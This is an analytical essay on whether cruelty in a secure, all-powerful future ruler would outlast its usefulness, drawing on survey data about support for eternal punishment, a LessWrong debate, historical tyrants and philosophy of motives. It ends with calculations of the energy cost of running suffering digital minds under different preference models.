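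In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai looked at violence in many cultures and periods, from wars and blood feuds to the beating of children. They concluded that most people who commit violence feel it is morally right or even required. A man who kills his sister for disgracing the family may love her, hate doing it, and still believe he has no choice.

Political mass killing seems to fit this picture. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors attribute 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69 per cent of the total, to fanatics. They aren't historians, and they say they are unsure about many of the classifications. They note that many fanatics act from sincere moral conviction and will die for their cause, whereas people with sadistic or psychopathic personalities are usually selfish. But they also think the leaders of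 fanatical movements almost always have such personalities, so conviction and cruelty may often go together.

If Fiske and Rai are right, a large number of ordinary people can come to believe that somebody ought to suffer, so it isn't very reassuring that most violent people aren't sadists. People who believe this have no reason to be ashamed of what they want, so they can campaign for it openly and write it into law. They may also keep punishing someone after a sadist would have got bored, because their reason for punishing doesn't depend on enjoying it.

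People who want to punish may care more about whether their victims can feel. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham reported in 2017 that thinking of people as less than human made participants more willing to harm them for gain, but not more willing to harm them for moral reasons. This makes sense, because punishment is pointless if the criminal can't feel it. Habryka's argument from the ideal cow therefore doesn't apply to people who want to punish.

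Not all of this violence is retributive torture, though. Fiske and Rai argue that people use violence to create, repair or end relationships. A father who beats his son for disobedience believes he is doing right, but the beating may be only a means of getting obedience. Most people who do want wrongdoers to suffer think the suffering should stop at some point. Those who want it never to end are the most worrying in a future with unlimited resources. Surveys could at least partly show how many such people there are.

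### Support for hell

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 1,084 people in six countries. They counted how many gave all three of the following answers:

- If there is no hell, people ought to build one where the wicked suffer terribly and without end.
- Evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever" (in reply to a separate question about how long it should last).
- At least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

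In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of people did so, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Similar questions gave roughly similar results.

Requiring three consistent answers removes many people who agreed with one statement carelessly. But if the six samples were about equal in size, each had only around 180 people, with a margin of error of roughly five or six percentage points. Agreeing that we should build hell is also easy when nobody can build one and respondents don't have to watch. People may say such things to express how much they hate murderers, without expecting to be taken literally.

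Taken literally, the answers would mean suffering on an enormous scale. One per cent of the people alive today is about 80 million. If a ruler tormented them for a billion years, the total would be $8 \times 10^{16}$ victim-years, or 80,000 times the total in the earlier example of a ruler with a thousand personal enemies. That would still be a tiny fraction of what one star could support.

The survey also bears on an optimistic argument in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that people often do good things because they are good, but seldom do bad things because they are bad. For instance, parents try to make their children happy for the children's sake, while most people who cause misery do it by accident or in pursuit of something else. If this pattern continues, powerful people will sometimes aim for the best possible future and hardly ever for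 the worst, so there is some reason to expect more good than bad.

MacAskill's observation seems right, but it is less reassuring than it appears. A person who wants to build hell for the wicked thinks that punishing them is good, and he may pursue it as sincerely as other people pursue happiness. He therefore fits MacAskill's description of people who do good for its own sake, although most others would call the result one of the worst things imaginable. The asymmetry is in what people believe they are doing, so it guarantees a good result only if their beliefs about what is good are roughly right.

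### Hundreds of millions of fanatics

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanatics as people who are completely certain about facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. They estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population, could count as fanatics.

| Ideology | Estimated number of fanatics |
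|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalism | 200–250 million |
| Radical Islam | about 400 million |
| Extreme ethno-nationalism | 50–400 million |
| Radical communism and other left-wing extremism | 5–50 million |

No survey measures all three features, so the estimates are mostly based on support for ideological violence instead. The figure for Muslims relies partly on a 2013 survey whose results are equivalent to about 350 million people supporting the death penalty for leaving Islam. The figure for Christians includes about 100 million Africans, because around 15 per cent of Christians in a survey of 19 African countries said that violence against civilians in defence of Christianity could be justified at least sometimes. It also draws on a survey in which about a fifth of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society, a belief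 that needn't involve violence.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the fanatic as someone who has no doubts, ignores the evidence of his own eyes and can't be corrected even when most people oppose him. Habryka objects that the estimate is at least a thousand times too high for people with those traits, and says he has probably never met one. He thinks most fundamentalists believe what they do because the people around them believe it, and would change their minds if those people did.

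One defender of the work replied that the description covers an extreme type, while the estimate plainly includes milder cases. He agreed that 200 million Christians was too many for the strict definition, but guessed that perhaps a quarter of them would meet it. Another pointed out that even people who could change their minds may never do so if everyone around them stays the same.

Habryka is right that the definition and the count don't match, because someone who says in a survey that violence is sometimes justified can still be open to correction. But his explanation of why fanatics reform is less comforting when the fanatic is a ruler. If people give up their beliefs because others push back, a ruler with permanent control could prevent anyone from pushing back.

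The number of fanatics may be less useful for the question of torture than either side assumes. Someone who wants the state to execute apostates wants them dead, which isn't the same as wanting them to suffer forever. A mild old man who has never supported violence may still hope that God will burn them for eternity. The survey about hell had far fewer participants than the surveys used to estimate the number of fanatics, but its questions were much more directly about wanting others to suffer.

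### Whether power selects for cruelty

Even if few people want others to suffer, rulers may not be typical. Suppose that a fraction $b$ of the population are sadists, and that a sadist is $k$ times as likely as anyone else to become ruler. The chance that the ruler is a sadist is then

$$\frac{kb}{kb + 1 - b}$$

If 1 per cent of people are sadists and they are ten times as likely as others to become leaders, the chance that a given leader is a sadist is about 9 per cent. If they are only three times as likely, it is about 3 per cent. Using the 7 per cent of everyday sadists from the student samples instead, the chances are 43 and 18 per cent. The result therefore depends as much on who counts as a sadist as on how much more likely sadists are to become leaders.

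The usual argument that politics favours sadists supports only the claim that it favours people who are willing to hurt others, whether or not they want to. The argument is that people on the way up often have to choose between hurting somebody and losing an opportunity, so kind people drop out. In the debate that followed the forum post of 6 May, one participant compared this to arguing that baseball must favour people who love running, because players have to run to get on base. Another replied that loving to run probably does help a little. The first participant answered that people who love running would take up some other sport, and that a politician who hurts people for fun wastes resources, gets a bad reputation and has trouble keeping allies.

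Sadists may still seek power, and the same participant accepted this version of the argument. A commenter under Habryka's post argued that anyone with a lot of power will end up hurting people, and that most people find this painful enough to be frightened of power. Those who don't care, or who enjoy it, have no such reason to stay away. Another commenter knew several people who had won scholarships through interviews selecting for "leadership potential", and who loved crushing other people's wills and bragged about being cold-blooded. They sound as if they enjoy winning and dominating more than causing pain, though such tastes can lead to a lot of pain.

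Habryka thinks that reaching the top of a country depends mainly on competence, which leaves little room for selection on anything else. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, and he thinks that a leader with many rivals couldn't keep power with a badly damaged mind. One critic answered that this pressure ends once a leader feels safe, and cited Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea as rulers who became more brutal when nobody could check them. Another doubted that competence and evil are separate, arguing that Stalin's paranoia helped him prevent coups and that he would have been worse at keeping power without it.

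Everyone in this exchange relied on anecdotes. Guriev and Treisman's figures on political killings vary enormously between dictators, so politics probably doesn't select only cruel people. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the dictators who killed people enjoyed it.

### The numbers people have guessed

Several participants in the debate gave numerical estimates, but none of them had measured anything. The estimates are easy to misread because they refer to different things.

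| Guess | Whose guess | What it is a guess about |
|---|---|---|
| about 3% | Habryka | the chance that Putin actively wants torture, as opposed to hating particular people |
| 5–50% | author of the post of 6 May | the share of people who would still hurt others for no strategic reason after gaining godlike power and feeling completely safe |
| under 5% | a commenter on that post | the share of people who would want suffering on a large scale after reflection |
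| about 1% | another commenter on that post | the share of people with more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure |

The range of 5 to 50 per cent covers anyone who would hurt people without needing to, including a ruler who tortures a few old enemies and treats everyone else well. The commenter who guessed under 5 per cent objected only to applying that range to mass suffering. He was willing to consider it for revenge of this kind, though he doubted the true figure was so high. Habryka's 3 per cent also leaves out hatred of particular people. The commenter who guessed 1 per cent thought sadists were more common among people who seek power, and raised the figure to about 10 per cent for a future emperor.

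In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler counts the wish to see wrongdoers suffer as a form of sadism, and he thinks it very unlikely by default that anyone would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. He gives no number and doesn't say how the survey about hell fits this view. Support for eternal torment, at 11 to 25 per cent, is well above the guess that under 5 per cent of people would want mass suffering after reflection. Both figures could be right only if most of the respondents who said we should build hell would change their minds after reflection.

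## Whether cruelty outlasts the need for it

People who now say that somebody should build hell might change their minds with enough time and better information. A ruler who tortured people on the way to power might also lose interest in it once there was nobody left to fear. But people sometimes come to love what they first did only because it was useful, and this may happen with cruelty.

### How a means becomes an end

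John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people first want money for what it buys. Yet a miser's desire to have money can become stronger than his desire to spend it, and can keep growing while he loses interest in everything it could buy. Mill thought power and fame worked similarly, although they also give some immediate pleasure. A man who first wanted power to protect himself could end up wanting it for its own sake, and if he spent years associating other people's pain with winning, he might come to want their pain for its own sake too.

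Mill also described how habit can replace desire. We first will something because we desire it, but after long practice we may desire it only because we will it, or keep doing it against our considered preference. A ruler who signs torture warrants every morning out of habit might be relieved to hear that he could stop, while a ruler for whom the warrants had become part of his happiness would miss them. Reflection should therefore stop the first ruler more easily than the second.

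Mill claimed that people desire nothing except pleasure and the absence of pain. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore saw a glaring contradiction between this claim and Mill's admission that people often desire money for itself. Mill had tried to reconcile the two by saying that the miser wants money as a part of happiness. But a pile of coins isn't a feeling, so it can't be part of a pleasure. Moore seems right, and his point also applies to tyrants, since a tyrant who has come to want power itself would not settle for the feeling of having it.

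In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) described motives that grow out of an earlier need and then stop depending on it. For example, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. His case resembles the ruler's because he kept the longing after wealth removed the need. But he presumably doesn't miss scrubbing the deck. People seem more likely to miss work they no longer need to do if they found it exciting or took pride in doing it well, so an interrogator who admired his own skill might miss the work, while one who hated the screaming would not.

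A commenter under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* used the word "leakage" for instrumental goals becoming terminal, and blamed it for much of what is wrong with the world. The commenter suggested counting a goal as terminal if a person defends it against change, and as instrumental if the person lets it vary. By that standard, ruthlessness would be a terminal goal for many people who had learned it, because they would defend it. Habryka expected reflection to undo most such leaks, because people get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone otherwise, and don't like to hold a value because of an accident.

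Boredom might well end cruelty that was only a thrill. The point about accidents is weaker, because everyone's values have accidental origins. A father who realises that he would have loved a different child, if he had had one, still loves the child he has. Learning that a value began by accident gives someone a reason to drop it only if he already doubts it.

### Rulers who had already won

No ruler has ever been secure enough to match the pure case, but some have come closer than others. Joseph Stalin had defeated every organised opposition in his party by about 1930. The worst of the killing came later, when he was safer than he had ever been but didn't know it. Oleg Khlevniuk, in *Stalin* (2015), puts the number of people shot in 1937 and 1938 at about 700,000, and connects the killing with Stalin's fear that hidden enemies would rise up in the coming war. James Harris, in *The Great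 Fear* (2016), argues that Stalin believed in conspiracies because his own intelligence services kept exaggerating them. Torture would have made the exaggeration worse, since prisoners invented accomplices to stop the pain.

Stalin's cruelty did not simply keep growing. He was even more powerful after the victory of 1945, yet executions stayed at a tiny fraction of their earlier level, while the labour camps grew to their largest size. In his last winter he had his own doctors arrested, and his successor Nikita Khrushchev later said that Stalin had ordered the interrogators to beat them. Nobody was challenging him, but he was old and ill and may have believed that the doctors were murdering Soviet leaders.

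North Korea is also a less clear case than Habryka's critics suggested. Kim Il Sung tightened his control after purging the last of his rivals in the late 1960s, which fits their claim. But Andrei Lankov, in *The Real North Korea* (2013), thinks repression eased somewhat under Kim's son, and explains the family's brutality mostly as a way to survive.

Other rulers became gentler. In 43 BC the future emperor Augustus and two allies published lists of Romans whom anyone could kill for a reward. The ancient historian Appian counted about 300 senators and 2,000 other wealthy men on the lists. Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), stressed that the three men needed their victims' property to pay soldiers. Augustus was much milder once he ruled alone, as one would expect if the killing had been a means rather than an end. But the philosopher Seneca said he would not call worn-out cruelty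 mercy.

The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 261 BC. In an inscription, he reports that 100,000 people died and that he deported 150,000 more, and says he is deeply sorry. He then promoted kindness to people and animals for the rest of his reign. However, he did not give up Kalinga or abolish the death penalty, and he left this inscription out of the set he put up in Kalinga. Romila Thapar's *Aśoka and the Decline of the Mauryas* (1961) treats his new policy as partly a way to hold a varied empire together.

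One participant in the May 2026 debate had looked at hereditary rulers who lived under fairly little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled well, and nobles had controlled the rest. Another participant suspected that the claim about the nobles was partly a myth, since people have always liked to believe that a just king had wicked advisers.

Such cases are not a reliable basis for estimating how often cruelty outlasts the need for it, because there are only a handful and people remember them for being extreme. Rulers usually become more secure as they age, so the effects of security are hard to separate from those of age and illness. Secure rulers can also do more, so one who seems to have become cruel may have been cruel already but lacked the opportunity. Stalin's case may be the most useful, because his beliefs about his safety mattered more than how safe he was.

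### The argument from reflection

Habryka and those who agree with him expect better knowledge to remove most cruelty. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Much hatred rests on false beliefs or on fear.
2. A ruler who was secure and well informed would lose both.
3. The desires that remained would be mostly benign.

Habryka expects most animals and most AI systems, and possibly people too, to end up with very different values, and he doesn't claim that all minds come to agree about morality as they get wiser. His argument is about human beings, nearly all of whom love somebody and have some sense of beauty that others share. A LessWrong member who posts as MinusGix similarly thinks that most religious and political hatreds "dissolve under truth and reflection", and guessed that under 5 per cent of people would want mass suffering after reflection.

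The argument works well for fears like Stalin's. If he could have read his generals' minds, he would have known they weren't plotting. It also works for witch-hunters, who would have had no reason to burn anyone as a witch if they had known that witches didn't exist.

Removing the reason for cruelty is less likely to end it when the hatred came first. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. If somebody proved to Fred that Steve was harmless, Fred might look for another reason to kill him.

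A ruler may also stay afraid after the danger has passed. Another of Habryka's critics thought that a Putin who no longer had to keep his subordinates in check might find the freedom overwhelming or even painful, like a neurotic person at a first silent meditation retreat. He might keep hunting for plots because that is what he knows how to do. And a ruler who expects to live for a billion years has more to lose than any ruler in history, so he may worry about a plot with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

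### Cruelty with nothing to correct

Some cruelty doesn't seem to rest on a belief at all. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on s-risks, suggested under Habryka's post that some people would torture a trillion copies of Bob because they found it funny. He had in mind people who post flashing images on a forum for epileptics, and who enjoy the joke more because it has no redeeming feature. Such a person knows exactly what the images do. Telling him more about epilepsy would only help him to choose better ones. (He might get tired of the joke, which is Habryka's best hope here.)

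The 6 May post in the debate suggested that even an all-knowing Hitler could keep his hatred as a matter of taste, because he enjoyed feeling superior. The opposing debater doubted that tastes are so independent of facts. A person who gets food poisoning may stop liking a dish he used to love, because his liking depended on an unspoken belief that the dish was good for him. In the same way, Hitler's pleasure depended on his actually being superior, and he could find out that he wasn't.

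This probably describes some tastes. But a man can enjoy beating others at chess without believing anything false, and so can a man who enjoys making others beg. He has power over them, and the more he learns about his position, the surer he can be of it.

Indifference is also hard to correct with facts. One of Habryka's critics hoped, without being confident, that most ordinary people would widen their concern if they no longer faced scarcity or ignorance, but saw no reason why a psychopath would. A psychopath could know everything about how a robot suffers and still not care. Facts about suffering change what people do if they already care about it or want to care.

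### Getting smarter without looking inward

Even if honest reflection would remove most cruelty, the ruler would still have to reflect. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought it very likely that Putin would not, even with a superhuman AI that obeyed him, though he said he had no strong view. People don't like to change their minds, and they may not listen to an AI that sounds strange, contradicts their convictions or implies that they are bad. Stein-Perlman thought Putin might not even send out the probes needed to settle other stars. If so, the failure to reflect would also limit the harm, since a ruler who never left Earth could hurt far fewer people.

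Habryka replied that Putin is competent and knows the value of intelligence and information. Putin probably doesn't want to die, so he could improve himself over centuries, as slowly as he liked. He would be unlikely to want to become stupider, so he would keep each improvement. Habryka thought Putin would have to make an effort to stay the same for millennia.

The reply is persuasive about intelligence, but another commenter pointed out that a person can become much cleverer and better informed without examining his values. A ruler might use a better memory to remember every insult. One critic did not expect Putin to become suddenly compassionate if he cleared the plaque from his brain, and Habryka answered that he had been talking only about intelligence. Another commenter worried that narcissists, who find honest self-examination painful, might instead seek ever more extravagant admiration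 while believing they were becoming deeply reflective.

Long lives do give rulers more chances to reflect. If a cruel ruler has a 5 per cent chance in each century of looking honestly at what he wants and giving up cruelty for good, the chance that he is still cruel after ten thousand years is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. But the 5 per cent is invented, and the real figure may differ from person to person. If one ruler in five never looks, that fifth will stay cruel however long they live. Victims would also suffer until a ruler changed, and the first few centuries could be very bad.

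### What Hitler learns first

The post of 6 May argued that the outcome could depend on the order in which a ruler gains new abilities. In its example, Hitler acquires godlike powers of knowledge and self-control. In one version, he first learns everything about economics, sociology and psychology. He discovers that the things he blamed on the Jews had other causes, feels embarrassed, decides to erase everyone's memory of his antisemitism, and then gives it up. In another version, he first gains control of his own mind. He realises that learning might change his values and make him more like the people he hates, so he fixes his Nazi ideals in place, and learning the same facts afterwards doesn't change them.

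Learning the facts first seems obviously better, but according to the post, a man with ordinary biases may twist whatever he learns to fit what he already believes. To learn properly, he would first have to become more rational, which is already a change to his own mind.

One reply was that the second Hitler makes a mistake by his own standards. He hated the Jews because he believed they caused various harms, so he saw getting rid of them as a means of preventing those harms. Someone who uses a means to an end should want to know if it doesn't work. If he turns the means into a permanent goal, it will compete with the goals it was supposed to serve. Similarly, a general who wants to win a war has no reason to make himself love one battle plan forever.

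If the hatred is only a means, the reply is right that Hitler shouldn't lock it in, but he would then have little temptation to do so. Someone who is sure that a bridge is sound has no reason to forbid inspections, and a Hitler who merely held a false belief would expect further study to confirm it. He might still lock in the belief if he feared being tricked. Otherwise, his wish to protect the hatred from evidence suggests that he already values it for itself, as Mill's miser values money. The reply doesn't address the danger that the hatred has become an end.

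In another reply, a participant appealed to Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolation, which uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes could come out in several ways, such as a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The participant argued that a proper extrapolation would consider every order in which Hitler could learn and change, treat disagreement between the resulting Hitlers as spread, and act only on what most of them agreed about. But the participant admitted that Yudkowsky hadn't properly explained how to weigh outcomes that disagree.

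That may rescue the definition, but it doesn't help with a real ruler, who lives through events in only one order. MinusGix objected that the example assumes somebody has botched the extrapolation, and that it describes an ordinary man with enormous power. A man with an AI to advise him would find better ways to protect his values than making himself believe something regardless of the evidence. This is plausible if he asks for advice before he changes anything. But if his values are cruel, an adviser that helps him protect them more skilfully could make things worse.

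### Fixing values in place

Value lock-in means fixing one's present values so that no later argument or experience can change them. One participant in the May debate thought this would be very strange and that few people would do it. Callous people may not want to start caring about others, the participant argued, but they will want to be free to think new thoughts, which may lead them to care. Another answered that religious people might lock in their faith to make sure they never lost it. He said he would want some protection himself. If his future self ever filled the universe with torture chambers, he would like his mind to return to its present state and work out what had gone wrong.

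That safeguard sounds sensible because he is a decent person. A ruler who wanted torture chambers could use the same safeguard to make himself cruel again if he ever became kinder.

Leaving values free to change also has dangers. The writer Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a large sum to take a pill that would make him slightly more willing to murder. Gandhi might accept, since the change is tiny and he could do a lot of good with the money. But each pill would make him a little readier to take the next, and after enough of them he would be a murderer and happy to be one. A kind ruler who kept adjusting his own mind could become cruel in the same way, long after he had any use for cruelty.

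Participants in the May debate suggested trying out each change and then going back to the old mind, which would read the record and decide whether to make the change permanent. Short trials would catch blunders, but only long ones would reveal a slow drift. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes the same dilemma for a superhuman AI, whose values might preserve a wrong morality if they were fixed, or drift away from anything we would recognise as moral if they were free to change. It proposes fixing a few fundamental principles and letting the rest change, but under a single ruler, the ruler would choose those principles.

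Lock-in weakens the hope that a long life gives. Suppose the cruel ruler has a chance $h$ in each century of giving up cruelty for good, and a chance $l$ of locking it in. The chance that he locks it in first is

$$\frac{l}{h + l}$$

If $h$ is 5 per cent and $l$ is 1 per cent, the chance is one in six however long the ruler lives, because more time helps him reflect only while his mind stays open.

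### A hatred that guards itself

Sotala was also the commenter who imagined a hatred of Bob that no amount of suffering could satisfy. He thought Habryka's idea of hatred was too intellectual. Sotala's hater is driven by fury at any thought of Bob, not by a conclusion that Bob deserves a certain punishment. Hurting Bob relieves the fury for a moment without removing its cause, as washing briefly relieves someone with a compulsion to wash. So he hurts Bob more, and once Bob is in the worst pain possible, he starts making copies of him. Sotala granted that nobody could rise to power while doing nothing else, but he thought someone like this might seek power precisely so that he could later act on the hatred without restraint.

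Habryka doubted that this would survive reflection, since it seemed to him "more like a dysfunctional loop than something people would endorse". He thought that the more instinctive a hatred is, the less likely it is to last once the hater has everything he needs and time to think. He was not imagining a genie that carries out every angry wish.

Sotala agreed that some haters would recognize the pattern and be glad of treatment. Others might feel that the hatred was part of who they were. Someone who hated Bob in this way would correctly see that giving up his hatred would make Bob suffer less. He couldn't bear that, so he would be careful to reflect only in ways that kept Bob in as much pain as possible.

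Sotala's hater is not irrational to refuse treatment. A mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her children, however much worry it saved her, because her children would be worse off. The hater refuses for the same kind of reason, and his refusal looks dysfunctional to us largely because we don't share his aim.

But the hater, unlike most mothers, is also miserable. Suppose someone offers him a different pill, which would take away his fury while his machines kept Bob in exactly as much pain as before. He couldn't refuse it on the ground that Bob would suffer less, and taking it would rid him of the craving that made him create copies. He might still refuse, because he thinks being at peace would mean letting Bob win. Habryka said it was "not implausible" for such a hatred to survive reflection, but neither he nor Sotala had any evidence about how many people would turn down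 the pill.

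## What suffering costs when resources are abundant

A ruler who stays cruel might hurt a handful of people, or more people than have ever lived. The number depends on how much energy each victim takes and how the ruler divides his energy between cruelty and everything else he wants.

### The price of one mind

Suppose that a digital mind needs about as much computing as a human brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this. He thought $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He considered anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible, and put the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at under 10 per cent.

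The next step is to turn operations into energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give figures for the H100, a leading data-centre chip of that time, which work out at one to two trillion operations per joule. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.) Taking the lower figure, to leave some room for cooling and other overheads, one mind draws

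$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{operations per second}}{10^{12}\ \text{operations per joule}} = 1{,}000\ \text{watts}$$

That is about as much power as a small electric heater uses. Over a year it comes to 8.8 megawatt-hours, which costs roughly 880 dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

The price depends on several assumptions. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does, so his figure is a guide to suffering only if a mind that performs like a brain also feels like one. He assumed that the computer has enough memory, fast enough data transfer and the right software, which he thought might be very hard to write. The price also excludes building the chips. Across the range he considered plausible, the power needed for a single mind varies from 10 watts to 100 kilowatts. At $10^{21}$ operations a second, it would be a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. A mind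 much simpler than a human one might be able to suffer using far less power.

More efficient chips would reduce the energy needed to run a mind. Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary silicon chips could become at most about two hundred times as efficient as those of 2023. They based this limit on the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging the wires between them and in leakage. At that limit, a mind would draw about 5 watts, less than a human brain uses. The estimate leaves out reversible computing, a different design that could in principle avoid much of the loss, so 5 watts isn't a firm minimum.

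The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, enough to run about $4 \times 10^{23}$ minds at a kilowatt each. Bostrom's estimate of $10^{25}$ minds per star implies about 38 watts each, which is between what 2023 chips would need and the limit. At a kilowatt each, eight billion minds, one for everybody now alive, would need 8 terawatts, which is less than half the power humanity uses today and about 2 parts in $10^{14}$ of the Sun's output.

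The same figures can help check more alarming claims. One LessWrong member wrote that a small local cluster of computers might run $10^{15}$ human-years of experience every second, and that if anyone could own such a cluster, somebody would use it for torture. A human-year at one kilowatt takes about $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ joules, so running $10^{15}$ of them every second would take $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ watts, or 8 per cent of the Sun's output. Even at 5 watts per mind, the cluster would need nearly a million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

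The same writer later lowered the figure by eighteen orders of magnitude, to at most a thousandth of a human-year per second for a football field of solar panels. That is still a little generous for present chips. A field of that size might produce 1.4 megawatts at noon, enough for 1,400 minds, or about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ human-years per second. Tormenting 1,400 minds would be horrific, but many human tyrants have hurt more people than that. Causing suffering on an astronomical scale would require control of a large share of a star's energy.

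### What abundance makes cheap

Abundance removes many reasons to exploit people, but it also makes weak wishes easier to act on. Suppose a man would be mildly pleased to know that an old schoolmate who once humiliated him was in agony. Today he does nothing about it, because he would have to give up things he wants much more and would probably go to prison. If the cost fell to 880 dollars a year and nobody could punish him, he might go ahead without being any crueller than before, much as people buy a gadget they hardly want because it is on sale.

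Abundance also makes it easier to act on weak kindness, so it doesn't favour cruelty as such. But the wishes people act on now may not be the ones they would act on as rulers. Someone who wouldn't give up a month's wages to fulfil a wish might, as a ruler, give up a billionth of the Sun's output for it, which would run nearly 400 trillion minds. Whether he would use that much depends on how the wish changes as he gets richer.

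### Three ways to divide a budget

Suppose the ruler has $R$ watts to divide among projects such as building palaces, supporting a large population of happy people, and causing suffering.

If he has a satiable preference for $N$ victims and each victim takes $c$ watts, the share of his budget that he spends on them is

$$\frac{cN}{R}$$

Torturing a thousand enemies at a kilowatt each would take one megawatt. That is 5 parts in $10^8$ of the roughly 20 terawatts humanity uses now, and 3 parts in $10^{21}$ of the Sun's output.

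A logarithmic preference is one kind of scaling preference. Each doubling of what he spends on a project pleases him as much as the previous doubling did. If he spends $x_i$ watts on project $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight he gives it (with all the weights adding up to 1), he tries to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i a_i \ln x_i$$

One more watt for project $i$ is then worth $a_i/x_i$ to him. He gains by moving watts to projects where they are worth more, so he keeps moving them until $a_i/x_i$ is the same for every project. That happens when $x_i = a_i R$, so each project gets a share of his budget equal to its weight, however large the budget is. If suffering has a weight of one millionth, it gets a millionth of the budget. One star then gives him about $4 \times 10^{17}$ victims, and ten stars give him ten times as many.

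Taken literally, this formula would have even a beggar spend a millionth of his income on cruelty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and he couldn't bear to spend nothing. A more realistic version replaces $\ln x$ for suffering with $\ln(x + k)$, where $k$ is a small amount such as one kilowatt. Writing $a$ for the weight he gives suffering, his spending on it becomes

$$x = aR - (1 - a)k$$

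This is negative until $R$ passes about $k/a$, so below that threshold he devotes no energy to torture. With a weight of one millionth, the threshold is a gigawatt. Humanity uses about 2.5 kilowatts per person, so an ordinary man with this preference would never come close to acting on it and might not know he had it. If he controlled all 20 terawatts that humanity uses, he would have about 20,000 victims. Good behaviour under scarcity is therefore weak evidence of what someone would do with the energy of a star.

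With a linear preference, he values the millionth victim as much as the first, so he puts all his resources into whichever project gives him the most value per watt. If he values a watt used for good lives at 1, he will use no watts for suffering when he values that use at 0.99, and all of them when he values it at 1.01.

| What the ruler wants | Victims with the energy humanity uses now | With one star | With a galaxy of 100 billion stars |
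|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed 1,000 victims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| suffering, logarithmically, with a weight of one millionth | 20,000 | $4 \times 10^{17}$ | $4 \times 10^{28}$ |
| suffering, linearly, as his strongest wish | 20 billion | $4 \times 10^{23}$ | $4 \times 10^{34}$ |
| suffering, linearly, but something else slightly more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real people want some things up to a point and other things without any obvious limit. How much a very rich ruler devotes to a wish depends less on how strong it is than on whether he can ever have enough. Suppose he strongly wants a long life, a splendid house and safety for his family, and can get enough of each. He also has one weak wish that is linear, meaning he values each additional unit as much as the last. He will satisfy the strong wishes first, but even if they take an entire star, a ruler with a hundred billion stars has all the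 others left for the weak one.

Both benign and malign wishes can be limitless. Habryka remarks that nearly everyone wants children, who will want children of their own, and Sotala describes a hater who can never hurt Bob enough. If a ruler had both wishes, and the value he placed on each rose linearly with the resources spent on it, even a slight preference for one would decide how he used the galaxy. If the value rose logarithmically, he would pursue both indefinitely.

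### Where each motive fits

A ruler who uses torture only as a means devotes no resources to it for its own sake. The amount he inflicts depends on his aim, and it can be huge while that aim lasts, particularly when he uses it to threaten a compassionate rival.

The number of guilty people limits retributive torture, but that number could grow with the population. Torturing 1 per cent of the people now alive would take 80 gigawatts, or 2 parts in $10^{16}$ of the Sun's output. If the population grew to as many minds as a star could power, and 1 per cent of the new people were also guilty, there would be about $4 \times 10^{21}$ people to torture.

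Endless punishment is worse still, because the victims accumulate. Suppose that ordinary people live for a hundred years, the population is stable, and one person in a hundred goes to hell and never leaves. After a hundred generations, or ten thousand years, there are as many people in hell as outside it, even though the believer still thinks the same share of people deserve punishment. He would eventually have to stop sending people there, let some out, or give up his other projects.

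Terminal torture can take any of the three forms, because a person can want a small amount of something for its own sake. Most people who love roses for themselves are content with one garden. A man who wants only Bob to be in pain, for no further reason, needs just a kilowatt. An extortionist who doesn't value pain for its own sake might still use the output of a star. The dangerous combination is a wish for suffering that is both terminal and scaling.

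### Bob on old Earth

Habryka claims in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that satisfying a hatred of Bob needs no more than the old Earth, and he is clearly right about the quantities. Bob needs a kilowatt of power, and ten thousand enemies need ten megawatts. The Earth receives enough sunlight to power more than a hundred trillion minds at that rate, which would be more than enough even for a ruler who hated every person now alive.

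Habryka applied similar reasoning to rulers who enjoy terrorising people. He thought such a ruler might well keep some victims, but was less likely to have a "scope-sensitive" wish, one that grows with the number of victims available.

The commenter who compared cruelty to art saw no reason why a taste for torture that survived reflection should scale differently from other tastes. People who love art aren't satisfied with the art already on old Earth, and they want future generations to have more. Habryka agreed that this case was much trickier. He said he had been writing about hatred of specific people because he considered an active love of torture far rarer.

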